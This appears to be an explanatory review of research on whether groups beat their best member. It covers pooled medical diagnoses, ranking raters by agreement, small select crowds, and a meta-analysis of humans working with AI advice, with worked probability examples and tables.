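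Similar skill may matter less when one kind of answer is much more reliable than the other. Kawachi and Kawachi (2026), in *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion*, showed 22 pairs of friends flickering images of natural scenes and asked whether anything in each scene changed. Individuals found 53% of the changes and reported a change in about 1% of the scenes that stayed the same. After discussion, the pairs found 70% of the changes, still with about 1% false alarms. Pairs were more sensitive than their better member, on a measure that combines the two rates (t(21) = 13.34, p < 0.001). In a follow-up experiment, 26 people judged each scene twice on their own, and their second judgments were no more sensitive than their first, so a second look probably does not explain the gain.

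The rule that two voters cannot beat the better one assumes that each is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" cases, which is not true here. Because changes appeared in half of the scenes, about 98% of individuals' reports of a change were correct, so a pair should almost always accept a report from either partner. If the partners' misses were independent, a pair that always did so would find about 78% of the changes. The actual pairs found fewer, either because some changes are hard for everyone to see or because partners sometimes talked each other out of a correct report. Kawachi and Kawachi suggest that in tasks like this, pairs may gain even when the partners differ in sensitivity, but they did not vary the size of that difference, so this is a conjecture.

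## Doctors reading mammograms, skin lesions and spine images

Medical images are useful for testing whether groups beat their best member because many doctors can read the same image independently, and later tests often show who was right. Between 2015 and 2018, Ralf Kurvers and several collaborators reanalyzed existing readings of mammograms, skin lesions and spine images. They combined the answers of doctors who had not conferred and compared them with the answers of the best doctor in each group. Random groups of radiologists beat their best member on average, but groups whose members differed widely in accuracy did not.

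Sensitivity here means the share of diseased cases a doctor catches, not the perceptual sensitivity of the contrast task. Specificity is the share of healthy cases the doctor clears. A doctor who flags images more readily gains sensitivity and loses specificity, so neither number alone measures skill. Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect reader and 0 for someone who flags images at random or flags all of them. A doctor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has an index of 0.70. The index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm.

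### Random groups of radiologists

*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. The mammograms came from screening women aged 40 to 69, and the researchers knew which women had cancer. The radiologists decided independently whether to recall a woman for further tests. On average, they recalled 76.2% of women with cancer and 33.6% of women without it, a Youden's index of about 0.43.

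The groups in this study were virtual, in that the radiologists never met. The researchers drew up to 15 radiologists at random, combined their existing answers, and repeated this 2,500 times for each group size. They tried three combination rules:

- **Majority.** The group recalls the woman if most members would.
- **Quorum.** The group recalls her if the share of members voting for recall reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold halfway between the members' average recall rates for women with and without cancer.
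- **Weighted quorum.** This works like the quorum rule, but each vote counts in proportion to the radiologist's log-odds of being right.

The quorum rules depend on the radiologists' accuracy, which the researchers estimated on half of the mammograms before testing the rules on the other half. For radiologists with the average recall rates, the threshold is about 55%, so a group of 15 would need nine votes for a recall, one more than a majority. The majority rule therefore caught more cancers than the quorum rules did, but it also raised more false alarms.

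All three rules caught more cancers than the group's best radiologist and recalled fewer healthy women. The weighted quorum was slightly more accurate than the plain quorum, which was more accurate than the majority rule. Accuracy rose with group size until about nine members and then leveled off. The best radiologist in a larger group also tended to be more accurate, but the combined answer stayed ahead.

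The quorum threshold also lets a group choose which mistakes to reduce. At one threshold, groups of five caught 86.1% of cancers with about as many false alarms as a single radiologist. At another, they caught about as many cancers as a single radiologist and cut the false-alarm rate from 33.6% to 22.6%. These gains are relative to the average radiologist, so the gains over the best one were smaller.

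### Sorting the groups by similarity

The title of Wolf and colleagues' paper includes the phrase "the collective outperforms the best radiologist". The result behind it is an average over random groups, which can be positive even if many groups do worse than their best member. If seven groups in ten beat their best member by three points and the other three do worse by three points, the average gain is still 1.2 points. A clinic has one particular group of doctors, so it needs to know whether that group beats its best member.

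In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016), Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues investigated why some groups beat their best doctor and others don't. They used the same mammogram readings and added 4,320 readings of 108 skin lesions by 40 dermatologists, which made more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. Every doctor had also rated their confidence in each diagnosis, so the researchers could test both the confidence rule and the majority rule. According to health-1newsworld's *Are Five Docs Better than One for Diagnosis?* (2016), a news report on the study, the researchers formed groups of two, three and five for the confidence rule and groups of three and five for the majority rule.

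The combined diagnosis tended to beat the best doctor in a group when the doctors were about equally accurate, but the best doctor alone did better when their accuracy differed widely. The pattern appeared for both cancers, both rules and all the group sizes, regardless of how good the best doctor was. In *Diagnoses*, a statement by the Max Planck Society, Kurvers says that if abilities differ too much, "it makes more sense to rely on the best diagnostician in the group."

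The mammogram results in the two papers are compatible. Both papers used the same readings, compared the group with its best member, and included the majority rule. But Wolf and colleagues averaged over all random groups, whereas Kurvers and colleagues looked at how the result changed with the similarity of the members. Radiologists drawn at random from this pool were evidently similar enough for the gains to outweigh the losses.

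Group size explains part of the difference. A rater who is right 80% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two 65% partners, but with four such partners the majority is right 81.1% of the time, if all errors are independent. A larger group can therefore beat its best member even when the gap in skill between that member and the rest is wider. Wolf and colleagues tested groups of up to 15 but did not sort them by similarity, and Kurvers and colleagues stopped at five. No one has measured how wide the gap can be in a group of nine or fifteen doctors before the best doctor does better alone.

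The researchers tested only the confidence rule for pairs, which matter in practice because many European screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram independently and discuss it if they disagree. Evidence on the confidence rule from other branches of medicine is mixed. Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2017), in *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*, formed virtual groups of medical students and found that the confidence rule did best in groups of up to four, while adopting the most common diagnosis did best in larger ones. Blanchard et al. (2024), in *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting*, found that equal votes clearly beat the average general practitioner, while the confidence rule did so only marginally. Both studies compared groups with their average member, so they do not test whether similar doctors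 can beat their best colleague.

Writers who cite the cancer studies sometimes leave out the similarity condition. *Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, reports that adopting the majority's view can make skin and breast cancer diagnoses more accurate than the best individual's. Centaur Labs, in *When experts disagree, who do you trust for your medical AI*, quotes the 2016 paper as finding that pooled judgments outperform the best doctor in a group, but ends the quotation before the condition. Centaur Labs sells labels for medical AI training data, and a buyer who relied on the shortened quotation might pay for several opinions when one good reader would have been more accurate.

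### How large a gap is too large

In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) quantified the gap in skill at which pooling stops helping. They reanalyzed two studies in which chiropractors, chiropractic radiologists and medical radiologists looked for serious abnormalities in images of the lower spine.

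In the first study, 13 raters each read the same 300 radiographs. Fifty showed an infection, a tumor, a fracture, an inflammation of the spine, or a defective or slipped vertebra. In the other study, 14 raters read magnetic resonance (MR) images, split into three sets of 100. Two sets had five raters each, and the third had four. About 31% of the MR images counted as abnormal under the stricter of two definitions, which required clear nerve root involvement for some conditions.

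For each possible group of three raters, the researchers followed these steps:

1. They randomly assigned 70% of the images to a training set and 30% to a test set, which gave 210 and 90 radiographs, or 70 and 30 MR images.
2. On the training set, they calculated each rater's Youden's index and identified the best rater.
3. They measured how much the three raters differed by taking the mean of the three pairwise differences in Youden's index. For raters with indices of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, the differences are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the mean is 0.20.
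4. On the test set, they compared the majority's answers with those of the rater who had been best in training.
5. They repeated all of this with 500 random splits and averaged the results for each group.

They then fitted a line to show how the majority's margin over the best rater changed as the raters became less alike. The majority won when the mean difference in Youden's index was below 0.17 and lost when it was higher. With three raters, the mean difference is always two-thirds of the gap between the best and the worst, so the break-even gap is about 0.26. That is the gap between a best rater who catches 85% of abnormal spines and clears 85% of normal ones and a worst rater who manages 72% of each.

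The table shows how many percentage points the majority's margin over the best rater changed for each 0.1 increase in the mean difference in Youden's index.

| | Radiographs | MR images |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 13 | 14 |
| Possible groups of three | 286 | 24 |
| Change in margin, Youden's index | −8.0 | −16.3 |
| Change in margin, sensitivity | +0.5 (not significant) | −13.9 |
| Change in margin, specificity | −8.5 | −2.3 (not significant) |

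As the raters became less alike, the majority did worse relative to the best rater, in specificity on radiographs and in sensitivity on MR images. A clinic that worries mainly about missing tumors would therefore have more reason to avoid mixed groups for MR images than for radiographs. For this reason, Kurvers and colleagues recommend checking sensitivity and specificity separately.

The threshold of 0.17 is close to the value calculated for majority votes. If the best rater is right 80% of the time on both normal and abnormal images, the two partners are as skilled as each other, and all three make independent errors, the majority vote breaks even with the best rater at a mean difference in Youden's index of 0.18. The break-even point would be 0.13 if the best rater were right 70% of the time and 0.20 at 90%.

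The mean difference also doesn't depend on the middle rater's accuracy. Three raters who are right 80%, 78% and 62% of the time have the same mean difference, 0.24, as three who are right 80%, 62% and 62% of the time. If errors are independent, a majority vote of the first group is right 83% of the time, three points more than its best rater, while a majority vote of the second is right 76% of the time, almost four points less than its best rater. Both groups are above the 0.17 threshold, but the first should still pool. The threshold therefore describes the typical group of three in these data, and a clinic that knows its raters' accuracies can make a better choice by calculating the accuracy of pooling for its own group.

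### Why the images were split

Choosing the best rater on one set of images and testing that rater on another keeps a lucky score from biasing the comparison with the majority. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time in the long run and read 90 images. If their errors are independent, the highest of their three scores will average almost 84% by chance. Comparing the majority with that top score would make pooling look worse than it is, because the top rater would still average 80% on new images. A clinic that picks its best doctor from past results faces the same problem, so the doctor's score on new images is the one that matters.

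The split also keeps luck from creating the link between similarity and the benefits of pooling. A rater who gets lucky on a set of images widens the measured gap between the raters and raises the score that the majority has to beat. If the researchers had measured similarity and the benefits of pooling on the same images, pooling would have appeared to fail when raters seemed dissimilar, even if they were equally skilled.

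Some luck remains in this procedure because, over 500 random splits, every radiograph was in the training set for some splits and the test set for others. A rater who happened to do well on these 300 radiographs would therefore have a high average in both sets. Testing the raters on images from a different hospital would remove this effect, but the researchers had only one collection of each kind of image.

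Small samples also make the measured gap noisy. A training set of 210 radiographs contains about 35 abnormal ones. If two raters each caught 75% of abnormal spines and cleared 85% of normal ones, and their errors were independent, their Youden's indices on such a set would still differ by about 0.09 on average by chance. That is half of the break-even difference, so a measured gap of 0.05 or 0.10 is weak evidence that two raters differ in skill.

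### Pooling or following the best doctor

Kurvers and colleagues recommend combining raters' answers if nobody knows how accurate the raters are, because the majority beats the average rater. If there are records of the raters' accuracy, they recommend using them either to choose between pooling and following the best rater, or to pool only raters of similar skill. In the 2016 paper, they also say that similarity in accuracy should be a key criterion for forming groups of diagnosticians.

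The spine data support pooling when nothing is known about the raters. Someone who picks one rater at random can expect average accuracy, so the right benchmark for a group is its average member. On the radiographs, the researchers formed 250 random groups at each of four sizes (three, five, seven and nine raters), and every group had a higher Youden's index than its average member. So did all 24 groups of three on the MR images. But on the radiographs, the gain in sensitivity for groups of three and five was not clearly different from zero by the researchers' main test. Much of the benefit in small groups came from fewer false alarms.

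Pooling also takes more of the doctors' time, since a majority vote of three doctors requires three readings instead of one. Wolf and colleagues suggest that two radiologists first read each mammogram, and that a larger group vote only on the cases where they disagree. Many mammograms are probably unambiguous, so most would need only two readings.

Following the best doctor when accuracies differ widely is sound advice for groups that give every vote equal weight. But if the accuracies are known and errors are independent, weighting votes by log-odds never does worse than following the best doctor. Wolf and colleagues' weighted quorum rule uses this idea, but it was only slightly more accurate than the unweighted version. Weights can't add much when the members of a random group are similar, and the researchers had to estimate the weights from 91 mammograms. Neither of the Kurvers papers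 compares weighted votes with the best doctor in groups with widely differing skill, where weighting should matter more.

Using either method requires knowing who the best doctor is, which is difficult in routine practice. The spine researchers had images with known answers, many of them abnormal. If a screening program finds cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women, a radiologist there would have to read about 7,000 mammograms to see 35 cancers, the number of abnormal cases in the radiograph training set. Someone would also have to find out which cancers the radiologist missed. Even then, the estimate of the radiologist's sensitivity would be rough. For many doctors, a hospital cannot tell whether the gap is above or below 0.17.

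All the groups in these studies were virtual, which limits how far the results apply to doctors who work together. The calculations assume that doctors would read just as carefully if they knew their vote was one of three. They also leave out discussion, and Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how majority votes compare with joint decisions made after discussion. Wolf and colleagues argue that avoiding discussion is an advantage because it prevents groupthink and saves meeting time. Koriat's experiments partly support this, since his pairs talked each other into wrong answers on deceptive questions. But discussion could also help if one doctor points out a lesion that the others missed but can see once it is shown to them.

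The virtual groups also share members, which makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. The radiograph study formed its 286 groups of three from only 13 people, so each person belongs to 66 groups. One unusually good or bad rater could shift almost a quarter of the points on the researchers' graph in the same direction. Kurvers and colleagues mention this overlap as a limitation, but they calculated their p-values as if the groups were independent. The direction of the trend is therefore more certain than its exact slope or the threshold.

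The choice of images probably made pooling look better than it would be in a clinic. Before the radiograph study, a chiropractor and a specialist in spinal radiology checked that each abnormality was detectable. This removed the abnormal spines that every rater would have missed, which pooling could not have corrected. In the MR study, two experienced radiologists supplied the correct answers, and a third settled disagreements. If radiologists tend to share certain misjudgments, a majority of raters will agree with the panel even when both are wrong. Leaving out the six images the panel disagreed on did not change the results, but it could not remove errors its members shared.

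As the researchers point out, abnormal images were also much more common in the spine studies than in practice. Youden's index does not depend directly on how common disease is, because it measures performance on diseased and healthy cases separately. But doctors may flag fewer images when they expect almost all of them to be normal. If their sensitivity then falls below 50%, a majority vote will lower it further. A quorum rule with a low threshold could avoid this, but choosing the threshold requires an estimate of the doctors' accuracy.

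## Finding the best rater without an answer key

A group that wants to follow its best member first has to find out who that is. It can score everyone on cases with known answers, but a short test often ranks people wrongly. Groups without known answers have to rely on their impressions of each other or on patterns of agreement, and both can mislead.

### How often a test ranks two raters wrongly

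Suppose rater A is right 80% of the time in the long run and rater B 75%, and someone scores each of them on 100 cases. A's score averages 80 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.80 × 0.20) = 4.0, and B's averages 75 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 4.3. If their errors are independent, A's lead averages 5 cases with a standard deviation of √(4.0² + 4.3²) = 5.9. A lead of zero is 5/5.9 = 0.85 standard deviations below that average, so if a coin toss settles ties, B comes out ahead in about 20% of such tests.

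The table gives the same probability for other test lengths and other raters B.

| Scored cases each | B is right 75% of the time | B is right 70% | B is right 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34% | 21% | 11% |
| 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 400 | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

More candidates make the problem worse. If A competes with four raters who are each right 75% of the time, A gets the top score on a 100-case test only a little over half the time.

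People are most likely to pick the wrong rater when the raters are similar in accuracy, which is also when the mistake matters least. Someone who picks the higher scorer of A and B can expect an accuracy of 79%, one point less than by always picking A. A rater who is 15 points worse rarely gets the higher score on a 100-case test. The advice to follow the best member therefore works fairly well despite sampling error when one member is much more accurate than the others.

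Deciding whether that member is far enough ahead is harder, as it was for the doctors. If an 80% rater has two partners who are as accurate as each other, pooling beats the rater alone only when each partner is right more than two-thirds of the time. A partner's score on 100 cases has a standard deviation of almost 5 percentage points, so the test can barely distinguish a 65% partner from a 70% one. Near the two-thirds line, though, the wrong choice lowers accuracy by only one to three points.

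Testing two raters on the same cases makes the comparison more reliable if they tend to fail on the same hard ones, because luck then affects their scores similarly. At an error correlation of 0.5, B beats A in about 12% of 100-case tests instead of 20%. On yes-or-no questions, an expert needs to check only the cases where the raters disagree to find out which is better, because raters who agree are both right or both wrong. If A's and B's errors were independent, they would disagree on about 35 of 100 cases.

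The top-ranked rater also has to stay accurate on new cases. This is why Kurvers and colleagues chose the best rater on one set of spine images and tested that rater on another. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of roughly 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. His forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for GDP growth and 32nd for inflation.

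### Partners who treat each other as equals

People who work together for long enough might notice who is better without a formal test. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, tested whether pairs account for differences in skill. They recruited 98 men in Denmark, Iran and China and had each pair complete 256 trials of a faint-target task. As in Bang and colleagues' experiment, the partners answered privately with confidence ratings, and the computer randomly chose one of them to settle each disagreement.

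The men gave their own and their partner's opinions nearly equal weight, whatever the difference in skill. Mahmoodi and colleagues call this the equality bias. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), a University College London press release, reports that the better partner was right in about 70% of disagreements. Better partners should have adopted the other man's answer in 30% of the disagreements they decided, but did so in more than 40%. Weaker partners should have adopted the better man's answer in 70%, but did so in only about 50%. Since each man was equally likely to decide, the better partner's answer prevailed in about 55% of disagreements.

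The 30% benchmark assumes that the man deciding can tell from the confidence ratings when his weaker partner is right. If he can't, he should always side with the better partner, which would make him right in 70% of disagreements. Siding with the weaker partner in a random 40% of them would make him right only 54% of the time. The ratings carry some information, so the actual loss in accuracy is somewhere between what it would be if he could always tell and what it would be if he never could.

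The researchers tried three ways to remove the bias:

- They showed both men how well each was doing throughout the experiment.
- They widened the gap in skill by secretly making the task harder for the weaker man.
- They paid the men for correct joint decisions.

The bias persisted each time, but in the earlier experiment by Bang and colleagues, the man whose confidence ratings were more informative got his way more often. Both results could hold if pairs adjust in the right direction but not far enough.

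Nobody knows why people do this. Bahador Bahrami, the senior researcher on the study, suggests that sharing a decision also shares the blame for mistakes, that weaker partners want to feel included, and that stronger ones don't want to exclude them. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which hides a clue to who is better. The evidence for the bias comes from men in three countries doing one visual task, although the press release calls the bias a universal human trait.

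*Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* (Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues, 2016) reports a remedy. Pairs searched a display for the odd item out, either answering privately and then discussing any disagreement, or deciding together from the start. When the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display, pairs who answered privately first gave that partner's judgments too much weight. Pairs who decided together from the start did better, and the more reliable partner dominated their decisions.

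Perhaps people give way more easily when they haven't yet committed to an answer. However, the remedy sacrifices independent judgments, which protect a group whose members are similarly skilled. Hertz and colleagues accept that social influence may hurt groups under ideal conditions. Raters who label data separately can't use the remedy.

### Ranking raters by agreement

*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to rank raters without an answer key or discussion. Everyone answers the same yes-or-no questions, and raters who agree with the others more often rank higher.

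To see why this can work, compare rater i, who is right with probability p_i, with a second rater, who is right with probability p. With only two possible answers, they agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability p_i·p and both are wrong with probability (1−p_i)(1−p). Their expected agreement is therefore

p_i·p + (1−p_i)(1−p) = (1−p) + p_i(2p−1)

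As a rater's accuracy p_i rises, their agreement with a second rater of accuracy p changes at the rate 2p−1. This rate is positive if the second rater is right more than half the time, so more accurate raters agree with the second rater more often. If the second rater is right 70% of the time, a 90% rater agrees with them on 66% of cases and a 60% rater on 54%. If the second rater is right only 40% of the time, the order reverses, with the 90% rater agreeing on 42% of cases and the 60% rater on 48%. If the second rater is right exactly half the time, all raters agree with them equally often.

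Since nobody knows whether any particular rater is better than a coin toss, Kurvers and colleagues average each rater's agreement with everyone else. In a pool of N raters, the expected difference in average agreement between raters j and i is

(p_j − p_i) × (N−2)/(N−1) × (2p̄ − 1)

where p̄ is the average accuracy of the other N−2 raters. Agreement between i and j themselves counts equally for both, so it cancels out. The ranking is right, on average, if the others are right more than half the time. The method can't rank two people on their own, because each agrees with the other equally often. With three, the ranking of any two depends entirely on whether the third is better than a coin toss.

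Agreement is also a weaker signal than a score. In a pool of ten where the others average 70%, a rater who is 5 points more accurate than a colleague will agree with the pool only about 1.8 points more often. But agreement can be measured on thousands of cases without anyone looking up an answer.

The derivation assumes independent errors and many cases, so the researchers relaxed both assumptions in simulations. They drew groups of ten raters from populations with different spreads of skill, gave them 10, 25 or 100 cases, and made their decisions depend on each other to varying degrees by having them copy one member. Agreement still correlated with accuracy in almost every population whose average accuracy was above 50%. The exception had few cases and the strongest copying.

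They then tested the method on four existing datasets with known answers, including the mammogram and skin-lesion readings from the cancer studies. The table shows the rank correlation between raters' accuracy and their average agreement with the other raters, which would be 1 if the two rankings were identical.

| Task | Raters | Cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
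| Skin cancer on images of lesions | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasts of geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two US cities has more people | 99 students | 1,000 | 0.84 |

The lower figure for mammograms may partly reflect how the researchers measured accuracy. They weighted sensitivity and specificity equally, but a radiologist's agreement with colleagues depended mostly on the healthy women, because only 27 of the 155 women had cancer.

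Kurvers and colleagues also found that, in all four datasets, the raters who agreed most with the other raters on 20 to 30 cases were clearly more accurate than average on new cases. Finding the single best rater takes far more cases. Majority votes were also more accurate in groups of three whose members often agreed, mostly because those members were individually more accurate.

The method worked in these datasets because the good raters resembled one another while the poor ones made different mistakes. It failed on what the researchers call "wicked" cases, which most raters get wrong. On those, raters who agreed more with the others were not more accurate. Koriat's deceptive questions are of this kind. As a possible remedy, Kurvers and colleagues point to a method from Prelec and others that looks for answers that are more popular than people predicted.

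### When the best rater looks like the worst

Kurvers and colleagues warn that the ranking can fail if some raters' errors are more correlated than others', although they found no sign of this in their data. For example, suppose five raters judge 100 statements. Thirty are false but cite a convincing source, and four of the raters accept all thirty. On the other 70, each of the four is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, which makes them 63% accurate overall. The fifth rater checks the sources and is right 90% of the time on both kinds of statement, but ranks last because the other four agree with each other more often.

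The four weak raters all misjudge the thirty deceptive statements, so they agree with each other on every one of them. They also agree with each other on 82% of the rest, or 87% overall. The strong rater agrees with each weak rater on only 60% of statements, because the two agree on a deceptive statement only when the strong rater also gets it wrong.

| | Accuracy | Average agreement with the others | The same, if all errors were independent |
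|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rater | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Each weak rater | 63% | 81% | 55% |

If all errors were independent, the strong rater would rank first. The weak raters' shared mistake leaves the strong rater's agreement unchanged but raises theirs from 55% to 81%, which puts the strong rater last by a wide margin. The correlation among the weak raters' errors is about 0.73, but anything above about 0.15 would put the strong rater last. The weak raters are also right more than half the time on average, so a group that checked only that condition would think the method was safe.

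Dropping the lowest-ranked rater would remove the only person who catches the deceptive statements. A majority vote of all five gives 69%, compared with 90% for the strong rater alone.

Developers often judge an AI rater by how often it agrees with human raters. Human raters who work from the same guidelines, under the same time limits, are likely to share some mistakes. An AI rater that doesn't share them will disagree with people in the cases where it could correct them, and may look worse than a model that has learned to imitate their errors. An accurate person could also look worse than they are when compared with a pool of AI models, if the models have learned similar mistakes from similar training data.

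The problem is easy to detect if someone can establish the truth in a few cases. In the example, the strong rater disagrees with each weak rater on about 40 statements and is right on 84% of those. An expert who checked ten of them at random would find the strong rater right on most of the ten about 99% of the time. The AI's own confidence may also indicate who is right, and researchers have tested this with human fact-checkers.

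### Averaging a few top-ranked judges

If a group has some record of its members' accuracy, but not enough to identify the best one, it can average the judgments of several top-ranked members. Mannes, Soll and Larrick call this a select crowd in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014). It suits such groups because people seem able to identify the better members more reliably than the single best one. People trying to pick out one expert are often misled by how confident or talkative someone is.

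The method can work even when it ranks some raters wrongly. Suppose five raters with independent errors are right 80%, 75%, 75%, 60% and 60% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 84% of the time, and a majority vote of the top three is right 86% of the time. If a ranking error puts a 60% rater in the top three in place of a 75% rater, their majority vote is still right 81% of the time, slightly more often than the best rater alone.

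In simulations and on 90 existing datasets, Mannes and colleagues found that averaging five knowledgeable judges was accurate across a wide range of conditions. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an earlier draft of their paper with less data, reports separate results for 40 sets of laboratory estimates and for professional forecasts of six US economic indicators. The table shows how much lower each strategy's error was than the average judge's. The small-crowd figures are averages over crowds of two to ten.

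| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who did best last time | 12% | 15% |
| Judge with the best record overall | 25% | 10% |
| Small crowd that did best last time | 34% | 26% |
| Small crowd with the best record overall | 42% | 24% |
| Everyone | 37% | 21% |

Small crowds clearly beat the apparent best judge in all four comparisons. Their advantage over averaging everyone was smaller, and it was statistically significant only for economic forecasts with judges ranked on the last period. So most of the gain came from not relying on one person, and choosing whom to include added less.

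The draft also reports an experiment on whether people use small crowds when they can. Eighty students repeatedly chose which of 11 economists to rely on for interest-rate forecasts. Those whose only options were one economist or the average of all 11 picked one economist 80% of the time. When students could also average any subset, they did so 59% of the time and made slightly smaller errors. Most chose too few economists, often just two, and only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time.

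Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, found a similar weakness in very small crowds, using surveys of professional forecasters in the United States and the euro area. Crowds chosen by accuracy over the previous four quarters had a mean squared error 16% lower than the full panel's, but contained only two or three people on average. A method that started with the full panel and repeatedly removed the forecaster who most worsened the average kept about ten people and cut the error by 26%. It probably did better because it accounted for how the forecasters' errors overlapped, which a ranking by individual accuracy ignores.

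*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Budescu and Chen, measures each judge's contribution by comparing the crowd's accuracy with and without that judge. Among 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, weighting judges by contribution produced more accurate forecasts than weighting them equally or by individual accuracy. A judge who is right when most others are wrong scores well on this measure but poorly on agreement with the others. However, measuring contribution requires knowing the correct answers.

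Selection has also worked in other forecasting contests. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri found small groups that outperformed the full crowd in a fantasy soccer game. *Crowd Prediction Systems* reports that small groups of elite forecasters beat larger groups of less accurate forecasters in both prediction markets and polls.

All these studies had panels with several good judges to choose from. Like any group with equal votes, a select crowd does worse than its best member if that member is far ahead. If an AI rater is right 95% of the time and the next two are people who are each right 70% of the time, a majority of the top three is right only 89% of the time, even though the ranking is perfect.

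## People advised by an AI: a review of 106 experiments

In most experiments that combine a person with an AI, the person sees the AI's suggestion and then decides; no fixed rule combines their judgments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed 106 such experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

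### What the review measured

The researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met their criteria. The main criterion was that a paper had to report the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. Many experiments had several conditions, so the review contains 370 comparisons.

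To put accuracy, speed and quality scores on one scale, the researchers converted each comparison into an effect size called Hedges' g. This is the combination's average performance minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of the participants' scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means the combination scored 5 points above the baseline. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

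On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical combination would score about 6 points above the unaided person and 2 points below the better of the two.

When a human and an AI form a two-member group, the better of the two is the group's best member. The human alone is often even easier to beat than the average member, because the AI was the stronger party in 249 of the 370 comparisons. A combination that beats both the human alone and the AI alone achieves complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy.

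The results varied widely around the averages. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the comparisons with the better party, so the experiments really did differ. In the 315 comparisons from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat the better party 140 times, or 44%.

### Gains when the human is stronger

The clearest difference was between experiments in which the human was better alone and those in which the AI was.

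| Experiments | Comparisons | g against the better party | g against the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.52 |

When the human is better alone, both columns use the same baseline. The gains of 0.46 and 0.40 differ only because they come from separate regressions over all the data. An analysis of just those 121 comparisons gave 0.39 for both, so the gain is probably closer to 0.4 than to 0.46.

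Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%. On bird images, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 90%.

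The hotel result requires no skill at judging when to trust the AI. Suppose a person has accuracy h and the AI has accuracy a. If the person keeps every answer on which they agree, and sides with the AI in a random fraction f of their disagreements, the person's final accuracy is

h + f(a − h)

Choosing at random between a person's answer and the AI's always gives an accuracy between the person's and the AI's. People who sided with the AI in a random 78% of disagreements would score 55 + 0.78 × 18 = 69%, which is what the participants scored. Random choices could not have produced the bird result, since no mixture of 81% and 73% exceeds 81%. People judging birds must have recognized many of the disagreements in which the AI was right, and kept their own answers in many of the others.

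Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, but this is a hypothesis because the review does not measure that second ability. The review tests whether it matters which of the two is better at the task, but not how much better. It can't show whether people and AI systems gain most when they are about equally accurate, as the doctors did.

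In decision tasks, people choose among options or give a number, as when they score an AI model's answers. Combinations of a person and an AI did worse on average in these tasks than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, combinations did better on average, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The difference between the two kinds of task was significant (p = 0.006).

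The relative skill of the humans and the AI may also explain some of this difference. In creation tasks, the combination beat the AI alone by a g of 1.07 and the human alone by only 0.52, which suggests that the human was often better than the AI. Many of these experiments used AI systems that wrote much worse than current ones.

### Publication bias and newer AI systems

If journals prefer positive results, small published studies will tend to report larger gains than big ones, because small studies will be published only if they happen to find large gains. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in the comparisons with the human alone (p = 0.002) but not in the comparisons with the better party (p = 0.44). The average gain of 0.64 over the human alone may therefore be too high, and the researchers did not correct it. They argue that a preference for positive results could not explain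 an average loss against the better party.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. The review uses the same data to identify the better party and to measure its score, whereas the spine researchers split their images into training and test sets. Reusing the data makes the baseline slightly too hard to beat, though this should matter little in experiments with many participants.

The results also improved over time, with g against the better of the person or the AI alone rising from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023. Compared with the AI alone, the combination did slightly worse in the 2020 and 2021 papers and much better in the 2022 and 2023 papers. Researchers may have learned to design better combinations, but they may also have chosen tasks on which the AI was weaker.

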